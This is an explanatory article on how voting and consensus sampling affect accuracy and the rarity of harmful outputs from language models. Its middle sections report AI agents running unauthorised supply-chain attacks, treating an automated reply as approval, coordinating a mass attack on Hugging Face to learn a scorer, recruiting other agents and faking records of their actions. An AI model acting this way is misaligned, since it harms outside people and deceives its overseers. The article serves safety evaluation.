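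Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On a general test set, each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. On a set of safety comparisons, they were equivalent to 1.37 votes, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. Hossain and colleagues caution that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

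#### Choosing models that differ

Using models from different companies does little to solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83 on the general set, and accuracy on the safety comparisons rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. But the weaker models also make more mistakes of their own. On the general set, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves reached 93.3%.

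A second model can still be much more independent than another sample from the first. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, drew seven answers per mathematics problem from gpt-4o-mini and found a correlation of 0.66 among their errors. Their correlation with the errors of DeepSeek-V4-Flash was only 0.07. In a small programming test with another pair of models, however, the correlation was higher with the second model (0.53) than among the first model's own answers (0.46). Developers therefore have to measure each combination on the task they care about.

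Shared errors also make a correct minority easier to outvote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Majority voting therefore loses correct minority answers in practice as well as in theory, although nobody can identify the right model for each question without a way to check its answer.

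These measurements cover unintentional errors, and deliberate sabotage may behave differently. If a model hides messages with a secret key, models from other companies are unlikely to have the same key, so consensus sampling could work against the hidden messages even if all the models make the same mistakes about law. Consensus sampling would fail if all the models had learned the same fault from the same poisoned data, or if every model in the server example recommended clearing out the logs.

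Consensus sampling also needs models that are similar enough to give the same long text a reasonable probability but different enough not to share a dangerous fault, and these requirements conflict. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model write the final answer, using short hints from several large ones. The answers would then overlap because the same model writes them all, and a small model is less likely to hide messages. But this shifts much of the trust to the small model, which can express a large model's unusual insight only if the insight fits into a hint.

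## Whether harmful behaviour is rare or common in a model's outputs

Voting, typicality penalties and consensus sampling all work by suppressing uncommon outputs, so how much they protect against harm depends on how often a model produces harmful outputs, and for which prompts.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to one request in 10,000 on average. A service that handles a million requests a day would then return about 100 harmful responses daily. If every request carries the same small risk, a vote removes practically all of them. But the model might respond harmfully every time to 100 particular requests and never to the others. The average would be the same, but a vote would remove none of the harmful responses. Because the average rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, developers have to measure the risk for each prompt.

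### Measuring risks that ordinary sampling misses

The obvious way to estimate how often a model responds harmfully is to ask it the same question many times and count the harmful responses, but detecting rare harm this way takes many samples. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing none. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when an output's probability is far below 1/n, it will almost always be absent from n samples. The count then can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one that is ten billion times smaller.

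Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They use importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They alter the model so that it writes harmful responses far more often, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability of response x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimate from k samples is

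(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model are then harmful. If each of these is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, each counts as 1/5,000, and the 250 add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's rate of harmful responses.

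In practice the ratio p/q varies between responses. If the altered model is much less likely than the original to write a particular harmful text, a single occurrence of that text gets a very large weight and can distort the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two models close, for example by having the original finish a response that the altered one began. Their estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals. It also relies on a learned judge to decide which responses are harmful, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

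### One typical response against 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues also compared a model's typical response with the rest of its output distribution. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set, without trying to trick them. For each request, they generated one response by greedy decoding, which roughly approximates the model's most typical answer, and sampled 10,000 more at a temperature of 1.

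| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is coverage, counting harmful responses instead of correct ones. A request that gets a harmful response only once in 10,000 times still has a 63% chance of being counted. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore doesn't mean that about three-quarters of harmful requests usually succeed.

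Testing a model's typical response can be misleading if the system samples its responses. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B look about equally safe when judged by their greedy responses, but over 10,000 samples Llama-3.1-8B responds harmfully to almost three times as many requests as Phi-4. Angell and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B at first but worse after 1,000 samples per request. A developer who compares models by their greedy responses but runs the chosen model at a temperature of 1 could pick the more dangerous one.

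The low greedy figures partly support choosing the typical output. Someone who sends a greedy system the same request 10,000 times keeps getting the same response, so repeating the request doesn't help them. But greedy decoding isn't necessarily safer for a single request. The 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to five requests. Suppose its samples are harmful 60% of the time on those five and once in 1,000 times on the other 227 that ever produced harm. Sampling once per request would then return a harmful response to about 1.0% of requests, against 1.6% for greedy decoding, because sampling would sometimes return a harmless response to the five requests that greedy decoding always answers harmfully.

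These are small models without a reasoning phase, answering one question at a time, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The reason for testing a system with the settings it will use still applies to newer models.

### The same request in other words

A greedy system gives the same response each time a user repeats a request, but rewording the request can change the response. Angell and colleagues used another model to paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. The probability rose from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from two in 10,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

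These are the worst of 25 paraphrases, and 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm an estimate of one in a million. But when Angell and colleagues drew ordinary samples for the paraphrases they had rated riskiest, harmful responses appeared sooner.

Suppose a system takes 15 samples and chooses between a harmful response and a harmless one by majority vote. If each sample has a 19% chance of being harmful, the harmful response wins only 0.3% of the time. If the chance is 45%, it wins 35% of the time, so the vote helps little. A change of wording can therefore determine whether choosing the most typical output protects against harm.

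Paraphrasing a prompt can also raise its risk well above one in a million, and in a large service a small share of high-risk requests can produce most of the harmful responses. Suppose one request in 1,000 has a 19% chance of a harmful response and every other request has a one-in-a-million chance. Out of a million requests, the 1,000 risky ones would then produce about 190 harmful responses, and the other 999,000 would produce about one.

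A developer can estimate how soon such a prompt will arrive. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ, the chance that n new prompts include a riskier one is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. When one prompt in 1,000 is riskier than τ, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including one. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the highest risks among the rest. But all of those paraphrases were harmful requests, and a public service receives mostly harmless ones.

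Attackers look for prompts that shift a model's output distribution toward harmful answers. If a harmful answer becomes the most common one, a vote returns it more often than a single draw would.

### When the tail is in the prompts

A system that always takes the most probable token doesn't sample at random, but it can still produce rare outputs, because a rare prompt can make them the most probable. Wu and Hilton studied this case in very small models by estimating how often random inputs would make a chosen token the most probable one. They used tokens for which this happened on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs.

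*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) extends this to whole responses from models that can only be queried. It counts responses that are extremely long or repeat themselves endlessly, which are more wasteful than dangerous. The method starts with 1,000 randomly generated prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It then varies those prompts, accepting only variants whose responses are at least as long as the shortest of the 100, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Each round contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimated probability.

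For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, three rounds gave a factor of 0.001, and 23.3% of the final prompts led to responses of at least 6,000 tokens. Multiplying these gives an estimated probability of 2.3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries. Plain sampling with the same number of queries would on average have found less than one such response. At high effort, responses of 20,000 tokens had a probability of 3.4 in 10,000. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 1.3%.

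On prompts from the same source, the rate of runaway length among ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. The fault was therefore rare in one model and typical in another. Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding for the open models, so taking the most probable token at every step did not prevent it. The prompts are mostly strings of unrelated tokens, and some estimates changed about a hundredfold when the prompts came from a different source, so these rates can be used to compare models but not to predict what ordinary users will see.

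### Agents that attack in a large share of runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found much higher rates of harmful behaviour in agents, which act through software tools over many steps. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. Each exercise named a permitted target, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be open by accident. They tested whether a model would carry out a supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in somebody else's open-source project to reach its target.

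GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. They think Astra may have attacked in some runs because it recognised that it was in a simulation. But many runs ended with the model stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

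#### Why a vote hides a 29% tendency

If every run had the same 29% chance of an attack, a majority vote over 15 proposed courses of action would result in an attack about 4% of the time, and a vote over 101 almost never would. The model would still attack in 29% of runs without a vote, but someone who saw only the winners of the larger vote would conclude that it doesn't attack. The 15 proposals behind each smaller vote would include about four attacks on average, so a developer who keeps only the winning proposal discards the best evidence of the problem.

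A model's tendency to produce harmful outputs goes away only if its output distribution changes. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that training for the highest average reward does not sufficiently control rare, severe outputs. Their method lets developers set targets for particular parts of the reward distribution, including the lowest rewards.

The risk also varied by scenario. In ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it acted against forbidden targets in 26 of 50 runs. If each run had that 52% chance, a majority vote over 15 runs would raise the chance of such an action to 56%.

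A clearer prompt reduced attacks far more than a vote could have. When Souly and colleagues added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the number of attacks fell to 4 of 49. Voting could deal with these exceptions only because the instruction had made restraint the most common output. At that rate, a vote over 15 outputs would choose the attack less than once in 100,000 times.

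In the same ten scenarios, before that line was added, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, so its typical behaviour included a useful warning. Nobody was there to answer, and the only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra took this as approval in 44% of runs.

#### Rare over a whole run, typical at one step

AISI had also seen such behaviour outside a simulation. In July 2026 it ran a cyber exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the ten.

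Harmful behaviour can be common at a particular point in a run even if it looks rare across runs, as it does here at 10 in 122, or about 8%. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the most serious of these runs and simulated the moment before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 pieces included. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

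An action can therefore be uncommon across whole runs and still be the most common choice once a run has reached a certain point. Voting at every step worked well in the million-step puzzle, but it would have selected this attack, because every vote would have come from a copy of the model that had already reached that point.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether continuing would harm real people. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they had answered yes. A safety test made up only of questions would miss this. The result also suggests a better use for a vote. Before a risky action, a system could ask fresh samples whether the action would harm an outsider, and stop if most of them answer yes. The researchers didn't test this safeguard, and how often the models answered yes depended on how the question was worded.

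#### Tests that disagree

OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from AISI, finding that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one OpenAI test, quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the permitted target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but both rankings can be correct because the tests used different tasks and conditions.

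Results for other kinds of misconduct vary just as much. AISI says that every model it tested for cheating, meaning completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means, attempted it. Yet in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage when four models worked as coding assistants on safety research. Because a misconduct rate describes a model on a particular set of tasks, a developer can't use a rate of 29% or 0% from one test to decide whether voting will be safe in another setting.

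### The July 2026 incident

Everything above about voting assumes that the samples are independent. An incident at OpenAI shows how that assumption can fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

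METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It describes how roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

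The share of agents that took part in the attack depends heavily on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents that used the message board took part. Among the 533 that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% did. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in all, the share was 3.5%. A large majority of those 533 agents would have chosen the attack in a poll, but that is weak evidence of what each would have done alone.

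Independent samples all come from the distribution P(y | x), where x is the prompt, but an agent that has read other agents' messages m draws its action from P(y | x, m). In the incident METR examined, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated data, a second reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds then dropped other work to join in. A single coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Other agents acted as recruiters and pressed agents with little budget left to sacrifice their own tasks. METR found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group.

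If every agent copied the first one to post its choice, their votes together would provide no more information than a single vote, as with perfectly correlated errors. In practice, agents influence each other less than that, but the messages also carried new ways to attack, which can raise the group's rate of harmful behaviour well above that of an agent on its own.

Counting the votes was unreliable too. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked some records of their own actions, though the cases it noticed were small tests. METR used other AI agents to read most of the material, and a small part of the communication was missing, so all these counts are approximate. A developer who wants independent votes has to collect them before the agents can read one another's answers, and store them where no agent can change them.

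## Correct answers that voting discards

Keeping votes independent prevents a mistake in one sample from spreading to the others. It doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, because most of the samples will then make the same mistake, and adding more samples only makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

### The limit on voting accuracy

Suppose a model gives the server administrator the advice about logs 50% of the time and the correct diagnosis 20% of the time, while its other answers are scattered. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of N independent samples approaches its probability as N grows. The two leading probabilities are 30 points apart, so the advice about logs wins if every share is less than 15 points from its probability, and the chance of that approaches 100%. The same argument works for any gap between the top two answers, so a plurality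 vote converges to the mode.

As the number of sampled answers grows, voting accuracy on a single question approaches 100% if the model's most common answer is correct and 0% if it isn't. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that accuracy converges exponentially fast in both cases. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share a hard ceiling, but it is only a limit. A vote over a few samples can do slightly better, because it sometimes returns a correct answer that a larger vote would reject.

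Coverage instead approaches 100% as samples are added, provided the correct answer has any probability. A single sample would have given the administrator the correct diagnosis 20% of the time. With 64 samples, coverage of that diagnosis is above 99.999%, but by the bound for small votes, the diagnosis wins the vote at most about 1.1% of the time.

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting by re-analysing samples that other researchers had released:

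| Test, model and samples per problem | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B, 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B, 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B, 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

On MATH-500, gains from voting levelled off after about 64 samples. On GSM8K, the gap was 3 points for the larger model and 13 for the smaller one, so voting discards fewer correct answers when the model is better.

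Coverage somewhat overstates the loss because it counts any sample with the right final answer, including lucky guesses. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 99% of the time. Numerical answers are much harder to guess, but 10,000 attempts at a school problem whose answer is a small whole number could still include a correct guess.

On MATH-500, many correct answers won with less than half the votes. Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting got 45% right. So more than half of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong, with its mistakes scattered over many different answers.

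This suggests that a developer could raise the limit by spreading the mistakes across more answers, perhaps with a higher temperature or more varied prompts. Bay and Yearick predicted this and published a plan for testing it, but left the test to later work.

### Harm on most questions, gains on average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted the individual questions that voting harms. He used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and drew at least 64 samples per question from each of two small models. A question counts as harmed if a vote over 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample.

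Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both results can hold because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose that on four questions of a ten-question test, the correct answer is the most common one, with a probability of 45%. On the other six, its probability is 20% and a particular wrong answer is more common. A single sample is right 30% of the time on average. A large vote is right every time on the first four questions and wrong every time on the other six, for an average of 40%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions but raises the average score by 10 percentage points.

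With four options, the largest possible loss is also smaller than the largest possible gain. If the correct option isn't the most common, another option is at least as probable, so the correct one has a probability of at most 50% and voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. If the correct option is the most common, its probability is at least 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 points. Bahuguna's largest changes were close to these limits, with losses of 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and gains of 66 for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

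The percentages of harmed questions make the damage sound worse than it was, because a question whose accuracy fell from 2% to zero counts the same as one that lost 47 points. Qwen is also the more informative case, since Llama was barely better than random guessing, which scores 25%. But Bahuguna had registered in advance a prediction that voting would harm at least a third of the questions, and it held for both models on 151 questions set aside for the test.

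Shu found a similar cancellation in mathematics. On 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems, a vote of 17 samples from gpt-4o-mini was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a single sample.

#### Signals that did not show when to vote

If a system could recognise the questions that voting harms, it could return a single sample for those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna estimates that using the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question could gain about 10 to 12 points over a single sample with Qwen and 11 to 14 with Llama. He then tested two rules, called gates, that try to make this choice without the answer key.

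The first gate drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise it held a vote over 64 samples. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as voting every time, and none of the 22 settings tested did meaningfully better. The gate had little chance of changing the outcome, because when six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 would usually return the same answer, and when they don't, the gate holds that vote anyway. It did use about a third fewer samples than voting every time.

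A better design would still work only if agreement indicated correctness, and here it was a weak indicator. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when its samples mostly disagreed. Bahuguna treats this as the largest unexplained result in the paper. But the 28.6% is 10 questions out of 35, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the difference between Llama's groups may be due to chance.

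The second gate used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, averaged over the whole response. Only one of the about 600 tokens in a response was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

Bahuguna then took 12,672 new samples from Qwen and compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely letter at the answer token. Even in samples whose answer differed from the winning one, the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as likely as the next. The reasoning has apparently already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter, so nearly every sample looks certain.

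This signal did contain some information. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones had odds above about 22,000 to one. But Bahuguna found no detectable difference between correct and incorrect samples for the same question. The signal may help a little to identify difficult questions, but it can't help a vote choose between answers to the same question. That fits Althoubi's finding that weighting votes by confidence never reliably beat a plain vote.

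An earlier version of the paper gave a single explanation for the failed gates, that confidence doesn't track correctness. Bahuguna has since withdrawn that explanation. He also tried to repeat the study with three reasoning models but couldn't afford to.

### Strong agreement on a wrong answer

When nearly all samples give the same wrong answer, the model may simply have a fixed tendency to give that answer, which each sample reflects independently, without anything linking the samples. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation.

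They took votes of 32 or 50 samples in which a wrong answer won and measured agreement as the winner's average share of the samples. They then estimated the model's preferences from other votes on the same question, simulated independent samples with those preferences, and divided the simulated agreement by the real agreement. A ratio of 1 means that a fixed preference accounts for all of the real agreement.

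For five open models on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, all ten ratios were between 1.00 and 1.06. The ratio should be about 1 because separate samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. The result confirms that samples can agree on a wrong answer without communication or special correlation if the model's most common answer is wrong.

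For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. But those samples came from an earlier project in which 53 people each wrote their own prompts. If different wording makes the model prefer a different wrong answer, samples drawn with one person's prompt will agree more than preferences estimated from other people's prompts would predict. When the simulation let preferences vary between votes, it produced more than enough agreement to explain the AIME result. We can't tell from these data whether GPT-4.1 differs from the open models because of the models themselves or because of how people collected the samples.

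The most common answer can change with the prompt. For GPT-4.1-mini, the winner of a 50-sample vote changed between paired runs on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME questions. Even where agreement was high, the winning answer was right only 42 to 83% of the time, depending on the model and test.

#### Newer models

More recent models make fewer mistakes, but many of the remaining ones are stable. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from professional finance exams and a set of calculations on financial tables. They made three variants of each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, paraphrasing, translating, or adding irrelevant text, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

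Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they shared, about 3.5 times as many as we would expect if their errors were independent.

These tests changed the question, whereas a plurality vote repeats it, but a mistake that recurs across paraphrases and translations will very probably also recur when the same question is resampled. The 23,170 observations come from only 800 original questions, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests, and they all concern finance.

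*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, claims more than its evidence supports. Each question comes with two different sets of documents. An error on the first version made an error on the second 6.8 times as likely for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times as likely for Gemini. The paper concludes that nearly all errors come from false beliefs rather than chance, but differences in difficulty between questions can produce such ratios without any false belief. If a model guesses on a tenth of the questions and gets half of those right, and gets 99% of the others right, an error on one version makes an error on the second about 12 times as likely. The errors from guessing would be random, and voting could still remove much of that error wherever the correct answer was slightly more common than any other.

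### Recovering a correct minority answer

Voting depends only on how many samples gave each answer, so a system needs other information to recover a correct minority answer.

#### Reading the reasoning

The text of the solutions is one source of information. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model called AggLM to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one. AggLM can adopt one of the answers, correct a mistake, or combine steps from several solutions. During training, it received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

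The model learns little about minority answers from most sets of eight solutions, because the majority is already right. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept every set with a wrong majority and added half as many with a correct majority. AggLM reached 50.0% on AIME 2025 with this mixture, compared with 46.1% when trained only on sets with a wrong majority and 46.7% when trained on all sets.

The table shows its results with solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and coverage is measured over eight samples.

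| Competition | One sample | Vote | AggLM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

AggLM closed 27 to 57% of the gap between voting and coverage. Without the training, the same model scored 44.9% on AIME 2025, slightly below voting. A reward model about 40 times its size, used to choose the best of the eight solutions, scored only about 40%. AggLM also improved on voting when a larger model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the solutions, though by only one point on AIME 2025.

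Part of the gain probably comes from AggLM solving the problem again. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote its solutions without a reasoning phase, and AggLM scored 17.0% on HMMT 2024 although coverage was only 16.1%, so it must sometimes have reached a correct answer that none of the eight solutions contained. Each competition has only 30 problems, so a gain of four points is about one problem.

AggLM's largest gains came when the leading answer had few votes. It did about as well as the vote when most solutions agreed, so there is little evidence that it can overturn a strong wrong consensus. It also needs training problems with known answers, about 40,000 in this case. That is feasible for competition mathematics, but to recover the diagnosis of the deleted file, a developer would first need thousands of server faults with confirmed causes.

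#### Asking a second model

Another source is a model with different weaknesses. Shu sampled one model seven times per problem and replaced one of the seven votes with another model's vote. His main analysis counted each vote only as right or wrong, so the replacement could change the result only when the original vote was four to three.

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash added the extra vote to gpt-4o-mini's, accuracy on these close votes rose by 24.2 points. When the models swapped roles, it fell by 11.2 points. In a small programming test, the second model was right 87% of the time overall but only 36% of the time on the close votes. Accuracy on those votes fell by 24.5 points, although this figure is based on just 14 cases. A developer therefore has to know the second model's accuracy on the questions where the first model's votes are close, not just its overall accuracy.

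When Shu counted votes for actual answers, as a deployed system would, the loss shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. One extra vote also can't make an answer win if only two of the seven samples gave it and the other five agree on another.

#### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule for finding the correct answer when only a minority of people give it. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer it. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

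In an example that PsyPost describes, most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% say yes, but people predicted, on average, that 75% would. "No" then wins because it got 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%. The rule works because people who believe that Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who know that it is Harrisburg know that many others will get it wrong.

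The researchers tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the rule to panels of language models and proves that, under its assumptions, the adapted rule does no better than a majority vote. This version estimates how often each pair of models agrees over many questions, and uses those rates instead of the models' own predictions to calculate the expected number of votes for each answer.

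Suppose nine equally accurate models choose between two answers, any two of the models agree on 80% of questions, and the vote is six to three. The expected count is 6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 5.4 votes for the leading answer and 3.6 for the other. The leading answer gets 0.6 more votes than expected, so the rule selects it. The same happens with any split, so the rule returns the majority answer whenever the models are equally accurate and all agree at the same rate.

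Ai and colleagues argue that the rule did poorly because language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves it less to correct. The calculation above suggests a simpler reason. An agreement rate averaged over many questions lacks the information that the human predictions supply about whether a particular question misleads most respondents. A closer imitation of the human method would ask each model to predict how the others will answer each question. Even then, the rule would work only if some models knew both the answer and that most others would miss it.

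They also propose an inverse version of the rule, which they prove has an advantage over majority voting under their assumptions. When a developer knows each model's accuracy x on questions with K options, they recommend a weighted vote in which each model's weight is

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5. The stronger model can outvote two of the weaker ones but not three. A developer needs questions with known answers to measure the accuracies directly, but Ai and colleagues also estimate them from how often the models agree.

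Weighting can't improve a vote among repeated samples from one model, because they all have the same accuracy. Ai and colleagues prove that a plain majority vote is the best possible rule in that case, assuming the samples' errors are independent once the correct option is fixed. A question with one tempting wrong answer breaks that assumption, so their theorem is compatible with Bahuguna's results.

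### Declining to answer

A system that can't identify the correct minority answer can at least abstain when agreement is weak. In the finance experiment of Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, a system that answered only when consistency was at least 0.8 would have answered 89.7% of the time. Its error rate would have fallen from 8.7% to 5.8%, because 34% of the discarded answers were wrong.

It also kept 60% of all the errors, and raising the threshold to its maximum of 1 would still have left about 58%. Abstention gave up far more answers with the smaller models on GPQA. Under a rule that required 75% agreement, Qwen would have answered only 59 of the 198 questions and gotten nearly half of those wrong.

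To choose a threshold, a developer needs to know how often answers with strong agreement are wrong on the kind of question the system will get. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring this on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on agreement in a new field. At the error rate in their finance experiment, 200 answers that passed the filter would include about 12 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.

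Abstention by itself doesn't give the user the correct minority answer. Six of the server administrator's eight samples agree, so at a threshold of 75% she still gets the advice about logs. At a threshold of 80% she gets no answer, although one of the samples contains the right diagnosis.

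## New ideas that typicality filters out

The administrator's diagnosis is a known idea that her model seldom produces. Choosing typical outputs can also filter out new ideas, and the loss depends on what the user wants. A mathematician who asks for a proof of an open conjecture needs one correct proof and doesn't mind if the other 999 attempts fail. A publisher who asks for 1,000 stories wants them to differ from one another. A proof checker can find the mathematician's one correct proof, but it can't help the publisher, because no single story is the right answer.

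### How AlphaGo came to play an improbable move

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at about 1 in 10,000. The move turned out to be excellent, and AlphaGo won the game.

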